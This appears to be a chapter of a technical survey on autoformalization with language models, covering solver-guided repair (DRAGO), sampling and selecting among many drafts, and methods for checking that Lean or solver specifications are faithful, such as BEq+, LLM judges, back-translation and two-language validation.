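*MathAdv* (2026), a test of theorem provers, adds human review. Its drafts first go through the compiler loop. A second model and a human expert then check the meaning and send back any discrepancies, and another expert reads every statement before it enters the collection. This is slower, but each problem in a benchmark has to be translated only once.

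### Repair with solvers

A solver also returns error messages, and if it reports that a problem that should have a solution is unsatisfiable, the translation is probably wrong. In Amonkar and colleagues' scheduling and puzzle experiments, revision removed most crashes and many cases where the program found no plan. It could not fix plans that violated the original constraints, because a program that returns a wrong plan produces no error message.

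Such silent failures are common. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that 82.3% of 1,495 wrong first drafts by two Claude models ran without any error. The share was 88% for logic problems and 39% for constraint and optimization problems in MiniZinc. It was 100% for planning problems, though faulty problem texts in the benchmark caused many of those failures.

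A natural response is to ask the model to review its own draft when the solver has no complaint. Vaccarino and colleagues tried this with four models on five benchmarks. The review spoiled 11.8% of the drafts that had been correct, and it broke more drafts than it fixed. Their alternative, a system called DRAGO, still lets a language model do the rewriting, but fixed rules find the faults and decide whether to keep the new version. There are three kinds of rules:

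- Checks of form test whether the draft uses the required names and types and gives each predicate the right number of arguments.
- Solver probes run the solver again on altered versions of the draft to locate a fault.
- Comparisons with the text look for mismatches that a program can detect, such as a problem that mentions five blocks and a draft that declares four.

The puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage shows how a probe works. A farmer has to ferry all three across a river, so the boat must end on the far shore. A model's MiniZinc draft allowed eight stages and treated them as eight crossings, which would bring the boat back to where it started. The solver reported only that the problem was unsatisfiable. DRAGO then removed one block of constraints at a time. Of the blocks it tried, only the rule that the boat alternates between shores made the problem solvable when removed.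 Deleting that rule permanently would have been wrong, but the result pointed the model to the number of crossings. The model rewrote the draft so that the eight stages were positions with seven crossings between them, and the solver found the solution.

In a bus-scheduling problem, a draft required drivers to cover work items 1 to 24, but the data ran from 0 to 23, with 0 as a placeholder. The language model reviewed its own draft and took 0 to be invalid data, and the repaired draft was still unsatisfiable. The probe then pointed to the coverage rule and reported the range of the data, and the model corrected the rule.

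DRAGO replaces a draft with a rewrite only if the rewrite runs, has fewer serious faults under the same rules, and does not obviously weaken the problem. For instance, a repaired planning draft must have at least as many goals as before. This prevents repairs that delete whatever causes the faults.

The table shows the percentage of correct results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one round of repair in both methods.

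| Benchmark | First draft | Model reviews its draft | DRAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic) | 85.0 | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| ProverQA-hard (logic) | 77.2 | 74.1 | 90.3 |
| Text2Zinc (mostly optimization) | 40.4 | 52.0 | 57.1 |
| CP-Bench (constraints) | 61.6 | 69.8 | 79.7 |
| Planetarium (planning) | 79.7 | 70.3 | 80.3 |

No method could score above 80.7% on the planning problems, because 58 of the 300 texts contradict their reference solutions. Averaged over the four models, DRAGO scored 12.9 points higher than the first drafts and 8.7 points higher than self-review, and it made 1.3% of the correct drafts incorrect.

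In further tests, ordinary repair from solver errors gained nothing on average in logic and planning, where nearly all wrong drafts ran without errors, but it gained 10.7 points on the MiniZinc problems. The rule for keeping rewrites mattered most in logic, where dropping it lowered the score by 5.1 points. Applying the same rule to self-review helped much less, so the quality of the diagnosis accounts for more of the gain than the rule does. Hirtz and colleagues' good results with a language model as critic may not conflict with this, since their critic follows a detailed rubric and the loop can run for several rounds.

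A drawback of fixed rules is that people have to write them for each formal language. Vaccarino and colleagues developed theirs by inspecting failures on separate practice problems. Their scores for logic and MiniZinc also count correct answers rather than faithful translations.

The main kind of error DRAGO fails to catch is a missing condition. In one logic problem, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but none of the first five types, so he must be the sixth, an ocellated turkey. The draft included the condition that each of the six types is a kind of wild turkey but omitted the condition that every wild turkey belongs to one of them. Tom could then be something else, so Z3 found the conclusion undetermined. That is a legitimate answer to a logic problem, and none of the rules flagged the draft.

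## Sampling several drafts and choosing one

Repair works on one draft at a time. Extra computation can also go into asking the model the same question many times and keeping one of the answers. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt k times, at a temperature above 0 so that the drafts differ.
2. The compiler discards every draft that does not compile.
3. A selection rule picks one of the drafts that are left.

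In their study of this method, Poiroux and colleagues tidied each draft before the second step by cutting off any proof the model had started, giving every theorem the same dummy name, standardizing the spacing and adding `sorry`. Without the shared name, Lean would reject good statements whose invented names clash with names in Mathlib, and a selection rule that compares texts would count two statements that differ only in name as different.

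### Pass@k and selected accuracy

Researchers report two success rates for this method. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of the k drafts is correct when checked against the known answer. *Selected accuracy* is the share for which the selection rule, without access to the answer, returns a correct draft. A user with a new problem gets the selected accuracy, which can never be higher than pass@k for the same drafts. The physics scores of Kabra and colleagues, for example, are pass@5.

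For a single problem, suppose each draft is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All k drafts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, this gives 83%. A benchmark's average success rate can be used as p only if every problem is equally hard. Suppose that p is 0.6 for half the problems and 0 for the other half, so the average is still 30%. With five drafts, the model solves 99% of the first half and none of the second, so pass@5 is about 49%, and no number of drafts will raise it above 50%. Whenever problems differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average overestimates pass@k, because many of the correct drafts are for problems that the model has already solved.

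Real benchmarks are at least this uneven. In *FormalEvolve*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) had Kimina-Autoformalizer write 100 drafts for each of 100 CombiBench problems. Of these drafts, 13.2% compiled and satisfied a language-model judge. By the formula, pass@100 would be practically 100%, but only 44 problems had an accepted draft. The ten easiest problems supplied 64% of all accepted drafts, an average of about 84 out of 100 each. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises, the judge accepted 42.1% of the drafts, and 71.5% of the problems had at least one accepted draft. The ProofNet results may overstate the model's ability, since its training data included ProofNet.

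The headline figure in *MathForm* is a pass@8 of 63% on FATE-H, a set of hard algebra problems, meaning that a language model judged at least one of eight drafts faithful for 63% of the problems. When two human experts read one randomly chosen draft per problem, they found 42% faithful. Part of that difference comes from the change of judge, but the number of drafts also matters. The compilation rate, which Lean determines in both cases, was 82% with eight drafts and 54% with one.

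### Fifty drafts from the models of 2024

Poiroux and colleagues tested the whole method on a corrected version of ProofNet and had people check the selected drafts. On the half of the benchmark reserved for final testing, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 31.0% with one draft at temperature 0 to 45.1% with 50 drafts, and Llemma 7B's rose from 10.9% to 29.3%. On the other half, they switched the filter and the selection rule on and off separately. The table gives the percentage of exercises translated correctly on that half. The next subsection explains majority voting and Self-BLEU.

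| Method | GPT-4o | Llemma 34B | Llemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft at temperature 0 | 26.2 | 16.9 | 8.7 |
| 50 drafts, no filter, random choice | 25.7 | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| 50 drafts, no filter, Self-BLEU | 28.4 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 50 drafts, filter, random choice | 43.2 | 21.3 | 16.9 |
| 50 drafts, filter, majority vote | 45.4 | 27.3 | 23.0 |
| 50 drafts, filter, Self-BLEU | 44.8 | 29.5 | 23.5 |

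Discarding drafts that didn't compile before choosing one at random gained 17.5 points for GPT-4o and 11 to 12 for the two Llemma models. Replacing the random choice with the selection rule added another 7 to 8 points for the Llemma models but only about 2 for GPT-4o.

Filtering out drafts that don't compile helps because these models often failed to write valid Lean. One random GPT-4o draft compiled for 33.3% of the exercises, while at least one of 50 drafts compiled for 65.6%. The share of exercises for which a randomly chosen compiling draft was faithful rose by less, so the gap between the compile rate and faithfulness widened from 7.6 to 22.4 points. Compiler feedback also widened this gap in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

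GPT-4o's selected accuracy rose from 25.7% with one draft to 34.4% with five, 38.8% with 20 and 44.8% with 50. To see what a perfect selection rule could achieve, Poiroux and colleagues also measured pass@k for small open models with up to 1,000 drafts per exercise, using BEq+ as the test. For one model, apparently Llemma 7B judging by its starting value, pass@k rose from 4.11% with one draft to 40.54% with 1,000. By the same test, Self-BLEU's choice from 50 Llemma 7B drafts was right for 11.5% of the exercises. The researchers concluded that models often write a correct draft and that the bottleneck is finding it. The 40.54% may be slightly too high, because BEq+ rarely accepts a wrong draft but is more likely to do so at least once in 1,000 drafts.

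The best temperature rose with the number of drafts. The model from the first section gives 0.6 to `div` and 0.4 to the correct `mod`. If the rest of each draft is right, the chance that at least one of five drafts is correct is 0% at temperature 0, 84% at temperature 0.5, 92% at temperature 1 and 95% at temperature 2. But a higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely elsewhere in the draft. With a single draft, that harm outweighs the benefit, but with 100 drafts, most can be wrong as long as one is right. Poiroux and colleagues chose 0.7 for their 50 drafts.

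### Three rules for choosing

Suppose five drafts of the rows-of-girls problem compile:

```
1. (n : ℕ) (h : n % 8 = 7) : n % 4 = 3
2. (girls : ℕ) (h : girls % 8 = 7) : girls % 4 = 3
3. (n : ℕ) : n % 8 = 7 → n % 4 = 3
4. (n : ℕ) (h : n % 8 = 7) : n % 2 = 1
5. (n : ℕ) (h : n % 8 = 7) : n % 2 = 1
```

The first three are correct. The last two make the mistake from the first section and state only that the number of girls is odd.

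*Majority voting* returns the text that occurs most often. Drafts 4 and 5 are the only identical pair, so their wrong version wins with two votes. This happens easily because a correct statement can be written in many ways, which splits the vote among correct drafts. With long statements, often no two drafts match exactly, and the vote is then little better than a random choice.

*Self-BLEU* returns the draft that most resembles the others. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many short runs of words two texts share. If every symbol counts as a word, draft 1 has an average score of 0.74 against the other four, and drafts 4 and 5 have 0.71, so the rule selects draft 1, which is correct. Self-BLEU gives credit for near matches, but it compares only wording, so a draft that lacks the condition `n ≠ 0` has almost the same score as one that includes it.

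The third rule groups drafts that are *logically equivalent* and returns one from the largest group, here drafts 1 to 3. In practice, an equivalence test that is too weak fails to match some correct drafts and splits their group, while one that is too strong can prove drafts 1 and 4 separately, since both are true, and will then count them as equivalent. The rule also takes a lot of computation, because 50 drafts make 1,225 pairs and each pair needs a proof in both directions. Poiroux and colleagues used BEq+ for the comparison and found the results no better than those of the other two rules, which need less computation.

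When a solver can answer the problem, the vote can be over answers instead of formulas. For logic puzzles, *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) runs the solver on every draft, discards those that crash or don't yield exactly one answer, and returns the most common answer among the rest. Two drafts with completely different vocabularies can then count toward the same answer. But the winning drafts may be wrong translations that happen to agree, and the method doesn't work when the goal is a theorem statement, because there are no answers to count.

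### When the drafts share a mistake

If one of the three correct drafts above had also stated only that n is odd, all three rules would have returned the wrong version. All three pick the most typical draft, so they fail whenever the model's typical draft is wrong. In the example with `div` and `mod`, one draft at temperature 1 is right 40% of the time. The majority of five drafts is right only 32% of the time, and the majority of 25 only 15%, even though the chance that at least one draft is right grows with the number of drafts.

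*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this effect in question answering. For small models, a majority vote over 64 answers did worse than a single answer on most of the hard science questions tested. Reasoning models may be more prone to shared mistakes. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Reasoning raised this share in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of competition mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. Neither study involved translation, but a misread sentence could plausibly have the same effect there.

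In *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), Acar and Goldweber had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten formal versions of each of 64 safety rules for Amazon's cloud service, and a solver grouped the equivalent ones. For 44 rules, all ten versions were equivalent. For the other 20, the researchers compared each selection method's choice with an expert's. The version from the largest group was too weak in five of these cases and would let a violation through.

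One of these rules requires logging for all methods in an API stage (a deployed version of a web service). Four drafts required logging for all methods if the stage has any. Three required the stage to have at least one method and all its methods to have logging. The remaining drafts formed two smaller groups. The first two readings differ only for a stage with no methods configured, which passes the version with four votes. In Amazon's system, such a stage has no logging and breaks the rule, so the version with the most votes was unsafe.

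Acar and Goldweber replace the vote with an ordering by strength, where one draft is stronger than another if it implies the other but is not implied by it. The search starts from the strongest drafts and moves to a weaker one only if a language model agrees that every extra case the weaker draft allows still satisfies the English rule. In the example, the extra case is a stage without methods, and the search stops there. On the 20 disputed rules, this procedure matched the expert's choice 18 times and was too strict twice, but never too weak. Asking the same model about each draft separately did much worse. It led to five unsafe choices, and the model rejected every draft for six rules. Judging the exact difference between two drafts seems to be easier for the model than judging a whole formula.

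The procedure still depends on the quality of the model's answers and drafts. In a larger test with 152 statements, the researchers found three unsafe choices and ten cases in which no draft was strict enough. They examined only cases that a language model had flagged, so they may have missed others. Choosing the stricter version suits safety rules better than mathematics. A safety rule that is too strict blocks some harmless configurations, but a theorem statement that is too strong may be false.

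### Letting a judge or a prover choose

Another way to choose is to have a language model grade each draft and accept the first that passes. In *FMC*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a Lean version, translated it back into English, and compared the result with the original problem. If the draft failed to compile or failed the comparison, the model got one more try. With one run per problem, 34 of 57 problems (59.65%) ended with an accepted draft, rising to 52 (91.22%) with five runs.

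These rates count translations that DeepSeek-R1 itself judged correct, so they are not rates of correct translation. In a separate test on 58 drafts that compiled, it accepted 93.8% of the correct drafts, and 69.8% of the drafts it accepted were correct. Those rates imply that it accepted 13 of the 26 wrong drafts. If a judge accepts half of all wrong drafts, independently each time, a problem with five wrong drafts has a 97% chance of ending with an accepted one. The true figure for the 57 problems should be lower, because the judge will tend to repeat its verdict on similar drafts and the separate test included geometry, where it was especially lenient. Still, part of the rise from 60% to 91% must come from the judge having more chances to accept a wrong draft.

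If the purpose of the translation is to obtain a proof, a theorem prover can also choose among the drafts. Lu and colleagues argue against settling on one draft in that case, because two faithful versions of a theorem can differ greatly in how hard they are for a prover. They kept all the drafts that their judge accepted and divided 64 proof attempts among them. On ProofNet, the prover completed proofs for 45 of 186 problems this way, compared with 34 when it used all 64 attempts on the benchmark's human-written statement.

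Some of that advantage is spurious. The prover completed 58 proofs from these drafts across ProofNet and CombiBench, but a manual check found that 41 of the proved statements were faithful, 6 were partly faithful and 11 were seriously wrong. Choosing by provability can favour statements that are too easy, as in the training of Mathesis.

### Cost, and what stronger models leave to gain

Sampling takes little compute with small models. On one consumer graphics card, Llemma 7B wrote 50 drafts for each of ProofNet's 371 exercises in about 11 minutes. Reasoning models need a lot more. Xie and colleagues used 161 million tokens on 4,798 problems, or about 34,000 per problem, including the checks. The drafts don't depend on each other, so a user with enough hardware can produce them all in the time it takes to produce one. Repairs have to run one after another because each needs the error message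 from the last attempt.

For the same number of calls, repair may work better than sampling independent drafts. *MathForm* compared three independent drafts with one draft and up to two repairs, on algebra problems of three levels of difficulty. With gpt-oss-120b, a single draft succeeded for 26.4% of the problems on average, three independent drafts for 41.1% and repair for 40.8%. With Qwen3-235B, which seldom wrote valid Lean at the first attempt, the figures were 7.4%, 18.8% and 28.8%. Repair gives the model new information through error messages, while independent drafts only repeat what it already tends to write.

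Extra drafts help less when the first one is usually right. By the formula for a single problem, a second draft adds p(1 − p) to the chance of success, which is 25 points if p is 0.5 but less than 5 if p is 0.95. Althoubi found the same pattern for voting. On the competition problems, going from one answer to eight gained 3.5 points for models without reasoning and 1.1 points for reasoning models. The reasoning models started with far fewer errors, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

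Lu and colleagues tested a search that repairs and recombines earlier drafts. With Kimina-Autoformalizer, it raised pass@100 on CombiBench from 44% to 58%. With the stronger Goedel-Formalizer-V2 writing the drafts and GPT-5.4 repairing them, it reached 88%, but plain sampling from Goedel-Formalizer-V2 already reached 82%.

Discarding drafts that don't compile helps GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as little as a compiler loop does. Only about 5% of their drafts for Zhang and colleagues' textbook statements fail to compile, so the filter can add at most about five points. Most of their remaining errors are statements that compile but have the wrong meaning, and a vote removes those only if the model makes different mistakes each time. Disagreement between drafts can still show a person what to check. In the logging example, the drafts split over whether a stage without methods should pass,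 which whoever wrote the rule can easily answer. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a misreading that the model makes every time would also produce it. Acar and Goldweber report no accuracy for the 44 rules on which all ten drafts agreed.

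## Checking that the formal version says what the text says

A draft can compile and be chosen by vote and still misstate the problem. Methods for checking its meaning differ in how much work they take and in whether they tend to accept wrong drafts or reject correct ones.

### Reading the draft

The most reliable check is review by a person who knows the mathematics, the formal language and its library. Poiroux and colleagues judged ProofNet drafts this way and evaluated each one twice to reduce their own mistakes. The work is slow and few people have the skills for it, so a study that relies on it can compare only a few methods.

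Readers also disagree about whether a translation is faithful. In one audit by Zhang and colleagues, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated 59 textbook statements. Three reviewers graded the translations from 0 to 10, with 9 or more counting as faithful. Two reviewers reached the same verdict in 75.9% to 91.1% of cases, depending on the pair. One reviewer accepted 36 of 58 translations, and another accepted 51 of 59.

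One disputed exercise asks for a proof that the map φ(x) = (x, 1), from a group G to the pairs in G × H, is an injective homomorphism. An injective map never sends two different elements to the same pair, and a homomorphism respects multiplication. The conclusion of Aristotle's version is `Function.Injective (MonoidHom.inl G H)`.

`MonoidHom.inl G H` is Mathlib's name for this map, and its type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism, so the theorem claims only that the map is injective. One reviewer gave it 10, and the others gave it 7 and 6. Both positions are reasonable. The type and the theorem together establish both properties, but a student asked to prove both would have only injectivity left to prove.

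Agreement was lower on 69 drafts that compiled but GPT-5.2 had rejected as unfaithful. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 69.6% to 74.6% of these, but much of that agreement is due to chance because most of the drafts were wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.12 to 0.27.

Zhang and colleagues later used Lean to show that a majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful drafts. One assumes `HasSum b t`, which for real numbers holds only if the series converges absolutely, meaning that it still converges when every minus sign becomes a plus. The textbook assumes only ordinary convergence, so the draft leaves out series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Another omits the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

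### Compile rate and shared wording

The measures that are easiest to compute do not assess meaning. One is the *compile rate*, the share of drafts that compile. Another is BLEU, which scores the runs of words that texts share. Self-BLEU uses it to compare drafts with each other, but it can also compare a draft with a *reference formalization*, a formal version written by a person, as Wu and colleagues did in 2022.

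BLEU is a poor measure of whether a formal statement has the right meaning. In the Lean statement about rows of girls, replacing the final 3 with a 2 changes only one of 20 symbols but makes the statement false. Renaming `n` and moving the assumption behind an arrow changes many symbols but doesn't change what the statement means. Poiroux and colleagues note that ProofNet had already reported only a low correlation between BLEU and accuracy.

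For the other automatic measures, Poiroux and colleagues calculated the correlation themselves. They took 65 combinations of model and method on ProofNet and compared each one's accuracy, as judged by humans, with its automatic score. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.655 for compile rate and 0.974 for BEq+, the equivalence test explained below.

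Compile rate is a poor measure of correctness because models differ in how often their compiling drafts are right. On half of ProofNet, Llemma 34B and GPT-4o each wrote drafts that compiled for 33.3% of the exercises, but 16.9% of Llemma's drafts and 26.2% of GPT-4o's were correct. Training can even raise the compile rate while lowering the share of correct drafts. On the research statements of RLM25, without the surrounding file, the original Llemma 7B with solved examples wrote drafts that compiled 5.1% of the time and were correct by BEq+ 2.8% of the time. For a version trained on a large set of translated problems, the rates were 23.1% and 1.1%.

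Compile rate is more useful for comparing different settings of a single model. Poiroux and colleagues found that compile rate and accuracy rose roughly together as they increased the number of drafts, and they suggest using compile rate when no reference formalization exists.

### Proving the draft equivalent to a reference

BEq+ tries to prove the draft from the reference and the reference from the draft, and accepts the draft only if both attempts succeed. It relies on Lean's *tactics*, commands that construct parts of a proof. Suppose the text says that 2ⁿ is even for every positive whole number n, and the two versions are:

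```
theorem reference (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : Even (2 ^ n) := by sorry
theorem draft     (n : ℕ) (h : n ≠ 0) : Even (2 ^ n) := by sorry
```

To derive the draft from the reference, BEq+ goes through up to three steps:

1. It runs `exact?`, a tactic that searches for a fact that finishes the proof, and counts a success only if the proof uses the reference. Here the reference requires `0 < n` and the draft offers `n ≠ 0`, so this step fails.
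2. It applies the reference to the draft's conclusion. The conclusions match, which leaves only `0 < n` to prove. A few general tactics try to do so, and a library search finds that a natural number other than 0 is positive. The derivation is complete.
3. If step 2 had failed, for example because the draft ended in `2 ∣ 2 ^ n` (2 divides 2ⁿ), BEq+ would have proved the reference's conclusion as an intermediate fact and then tried to reach the draft's conclusion from there.

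The reverse direction works the same way, so BEq+ accepts the draft. If the draft had no condition on n, it would still imply the reference. But in the other direction, step 2 would require proving `0 < n` with no hypothesis to prove it from, and BEq+ would reject the draft. The rejection would be correct because 2⁰ = 1 is odd.

Poiroux and colleagues tested BEq+ on ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 drafts of ProofNet exercises that they had labelled by hand, 1,142 of them correct. The *precision* of BEq+, the share of accepted drafts that were correct, was 98.0%. Its *recall*, the share of correct drafts that it accepted, was 48.3%. It accepted about 550 correct drafts and 11 wrong ones, and rejected about 590 correct ones, which were nearly one in five of its rejections.

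A typical wrong acceptance concerns Gaussian integers, which are complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are both integers. The reference is the statement that if one ordinary integer divides another in the Gaussian integers, it also divides it in the ordinary integers. The draft is only the statement that if a divides b, then a divides b. Each is easy to prove from the other because the simplification tactic in step 2 can prove the reference by itself, without using the draft.

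A failed attempt does not prove that two statements differ. BEq+ tries a short, fixed list of tactics, and two faithful versions may describe the same objects in ways that these tactics cannot prove equivalent. Recall was lower for longer statements, at 62.5% when the reference had fewer than 115 characters and 29.6% when it had more than 165. In a related check, Zhang and colleagues took 183 pairs of translations in which a person had confirmed one translation and two language models had accepted the other. With help from a language model trained on proofs, BEq proved 113 pairs equivalent. It could not settle the other 70, though most of them are probably equivalent.

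A stronger prover alone would not solve the problem. If a prover can prove both theorems from scratch, it can trivially derive each from the other, even if one is about prime numbers and the other about triangles. The test is informative only because it uses limited proof methods and because step 1 requires the proof to use the other statement.

Since BEq+ misses correct drafts from every model, its scores still put methods in roughly the right order. They do distort the distances, as the percentages that Poiroux and colleagues report for the other half of ProofNet show:

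| Model and method | Correct according to people | Accepted by BEq+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one draft | 31.0 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o, best of 50 by Self-BLEU | 45.1 | 23.4 |
| Llemma 7B, one draft | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| Llemma 7B, best of 50 by Self-BLEU | 29.3 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, one draft | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, best of 50 by Self-BLEU | 12.0 | 9.2 |

Sampling improved GPT-4o by 14 points in human judgments but by only 5 under BEq+. BEq+ runs on ordinary processors, so using it to check thousands of drafts is practical. But it needs a reference for every problem, which someone translating a new problem does not have, and an error in the reference can make it reject a correct draft.

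### Asking language models

An *LLM judge* is a language model that compares the text with the formal version and grades it, so it needs no reference. Zhang and colleagues instructed their judges to compare the main statement with the text and to check "for all" and "there is", the assumptions, and the kinds of numbers or objects involved. The judges ignore small differences in encoding but must reject a draft that defines a difficult concept by an empty placeholder, such as `def X := True`. A grade of 9 allows a tiny mismatch, and a 7 or 8 means the draft mostly matches but has a noticeable mismatch.

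Their rule accepts a compiling draft when both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade it 9 or 10. It matched the human majority on 54 of the 59 Aristotle translations (91.5%). The majority confirmed 44 of the 46 drafts the rule accepted, a precision of 95.7%.

The judges matched the majority in 54 of 59 cases, but this is less impressive than it looks because Aristotle made few mistakes. The majority found 47 of its 53 compiled translations faithful. Accepting every translation that compiled and rejecting the rest would have matched the majority 53 times, one fewer than the judges.

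The audit of Zhang and colleagues' own GPT-5.2 system is a better test, since many more of its compiling translations were wrong. One expert checked a sample of 70 accepted translations and confirmed that 67 were faithful, again 95.7%. The judges rejected another 67 translations, 13 of which reviewers had found faithful. If the sample is typical, the judges caught 54 of about 60 wrong translations and rejected 13 of about 138 faithful ones. Two of those 13 were reviewer errors, since Lean later confirmed that the translations were wrong.

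So the rule rarely accepts a wrong draft but often rejects a right one. For example, one exercise says that every contractible space (one that can shrink continuously to a point) is connected and has trivial homotopy groups (roughly, no holes). The draft used Mathlib's terms for all of these. Four reviewers gave it 9 or 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 9, but Gemini gave it 5. A larger share of a judge's rejections are mistakes when the translator is better, which matters most when an older model judges a newer one.

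The second judge, Gemini, adds little, since it accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Zhang and colleagues warn that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. A third judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the rule on 89.2% of their system's translations.

The verdicts also depend on how strict the judges are. When Zhang and colleagues varied the passing grade from 7 to 10, the gap between the share of translations that compiled and the share judged faithful ranged from 24.7 to 37.9 percentage points for the same drafts. Human strictness matters just as much. All three reviewers graded 44 of the accepted Aristotle drafts and agreed that 32 were faithful, so precision falls from 95.7% to 72.7% when a draft needs unanimous support. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of judges for software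 tasks, warns that when people disagree, combining their ratings into one label can make language models appear to match or surpass people.

Weaker judges can disagree a great deal. *FormalScience* (2026), a project to formalize scientific texts in Lean, had GPT-4.1-mini and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters judge the same drafts, and reports a correlation of only 0.28 to 0.37 between their yes-or-no verdicts. The smaller model was stricter. In over 95% of the disagreements on drafts by the two strongest translators, it rejected a draft that GPT-4.1-mini accepted.

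### Grading a draft in parts

A single grade does not show where a fault is. LeanScorer, the judge that Yu and colleagues used to evaluate Mathesis, splits the text into its conditions and conclusion. A language model then labels each part as a match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. It also looks for missing and added conditions. A formula turns the labels into a score between 0 and 1, and drafts pass at 0.6. One draft of an exam problem about a sequence scored 0.75, with three matches and a minor inconsistency in how the conclusion wrote a sum.

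If there are no major inconsistencies, the formula in effect requires about 60% of the parts to match exactly. Yu and colleagues want a major inconsistency to count heavily against a draft. But the formula as printed gives 0.75 to a draft with one major inconsistency and three matches, so their program may apply an additional rule.

On exam problems labelled by people, LeanScorer had a precision of 94% and a recall of 89%. Asking a language model for a single verdict, and accepting only if four runs agreed, gave a precision of 73% and a recall of 100%. LeanScorer did much worse on the 59 Aristotle translations, where it agreed with the human majority 45 times, against 54 for Zhang and colleagues' rule. Of the 20 translations LeanScorer rejected, 11 were faithful. Accepting every translation that compiled would have agreed with the majority more often than LeanScorer did.

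The comparison does not show which method is better, because LeanScorer ran on DeepSeek-V3, an older model than GPT-5.2, and was developed for school problems. In university mathematics, there are more ways to encode the same idea, and a judge that compares part by part may wrongly mark an unfamiliar encoding as inconsistent.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) takes the division further by linking passages of the text to the corresponding pieces of Lean and labeling each link as faithful or not. It also tests whether a judge recognizes when the available text leaves a passage open to interpretation. The judge prompt in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), written for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, likewise allows the verdict "uncertain", so the judge doesn't have to guess when a diagram, a definition or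 other context is missing.

### Translating back into ordinary language

In *back-translation*, a language model describes the formal version in English, and the same model or another one compares the description with the original text. The comparison is easier because both texts are in English, and a user who cannot read Lean can also check the description.

Liu and colleagues use this method for Java contracts. Their judge breaks both English texts into clauses, checks whether each clause of one appears in the other, and gives a score from −1 (a serious contradiction) to 1 (a perfect match). They average eight scores and reject drafts below 0.6. In their list-insertion example, one draft omits insertion at the end of the list, and its English description says that the index is "less than" the old length. The judge detects the difference, and the draft scores 0.525, which is below the cutoff.

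The draft that crashes when the inserted element is `null` scored a perfect 1. Its description says that the element at that index "equals" the inserted element, and a correct draft's description would use the same word. The draft uses the wrong one of Java's two kinds of equality, but the English word covers both. The Lean draft about groups of matrices has the same weakness. Its description would be "closed under products and inverses", the textbook's own words, which hides that Mathlib defines the inverse of a singular matrix as zero. Back-translation is good at finding missing conditions but poor at finding faults that depend on how the formal language defines its symbols.

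Back-translation did not work much better than direct judging in Liu and colleagues' tests. They measured the chance that a correct draft scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method reached 0.659, compared with 0.622 for directly comparing the text with the formal version and 0.610 for a simple back-translation. An earlier version that asked whether the two English texts were logically equivalent was too sensitive to differences in phrasing.

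How strict back-translation is depends mostly on the model and the acceptance rule. Yu and colleagues required four rounds to agree and found 93% precision but 50% recall. In Xie and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 accepted about half of the wrong drafts. Each round takes two calls to a language model, so Yu and colleagues' version needs eight calls per draft. Liu and colleagues' version makes eight comparisons and needs nine calls if it uses one description for all of them.

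### Writing the specification in two languages

Agreement between drafts is weak evidence of correctness if they share a mistake. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, try to make shared mistakes rarer by having a model write the same specification in two languages. They accept it only if a solver proves a version in one language equivalent to a version in the other.

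One of their programming tasks asks for the largest index i at which a list element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such index. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 the answer is 1. Of 30 specifications by Qwen3.6-Flash, eight allowed −1 as an answer for every list, so a program that wrongly returned −1 would pass. Only five were correct, so a vote picked the wrong version.

Dai and colleagues create the two languages anew for each task. They first collect ten specifications from the model, right or wrong, and an algorithm cuts these into fragments that become the languages' vocabulary. The algorithm chooses the cuts so that no formula has the same structure in both languages. For "if p then q", one language might have one expression for "if p then …" and one for q, while the other has separate expressions for "if … then …", p and q. The model then writes ten specifications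 in each language. Because it cannot reuse the structure of one version in the other, it has to work out the meaning again.

Dai and colleagues compared the method with voting and with a round trip, in which the model translates a specification into English and back and a solver checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. The table shows the percentage of accepted specifications that allowed every correct output in the tests and ruled out every wrong output from a set of faulty programs. HumanEval+ contains short programming tasks, and LiveCodeBench contains harder competition problems.

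| Method | HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 18.3 | 41.8 | 8.6 | 28.1 |
| Round trip | 23.8 | 70.6 | 10.8 | 41.1 |
| Voting | 35.6 | 62.7 | 26.4 | 57.9 |
| Two languages | 43.5 | 68.8 | 50.4 | 63.9 |

Qwen reasoned before answering in these runs. The two-language method had the best score in three of the four columns, but 31% to 56% of the specifications it accepted were wrong.

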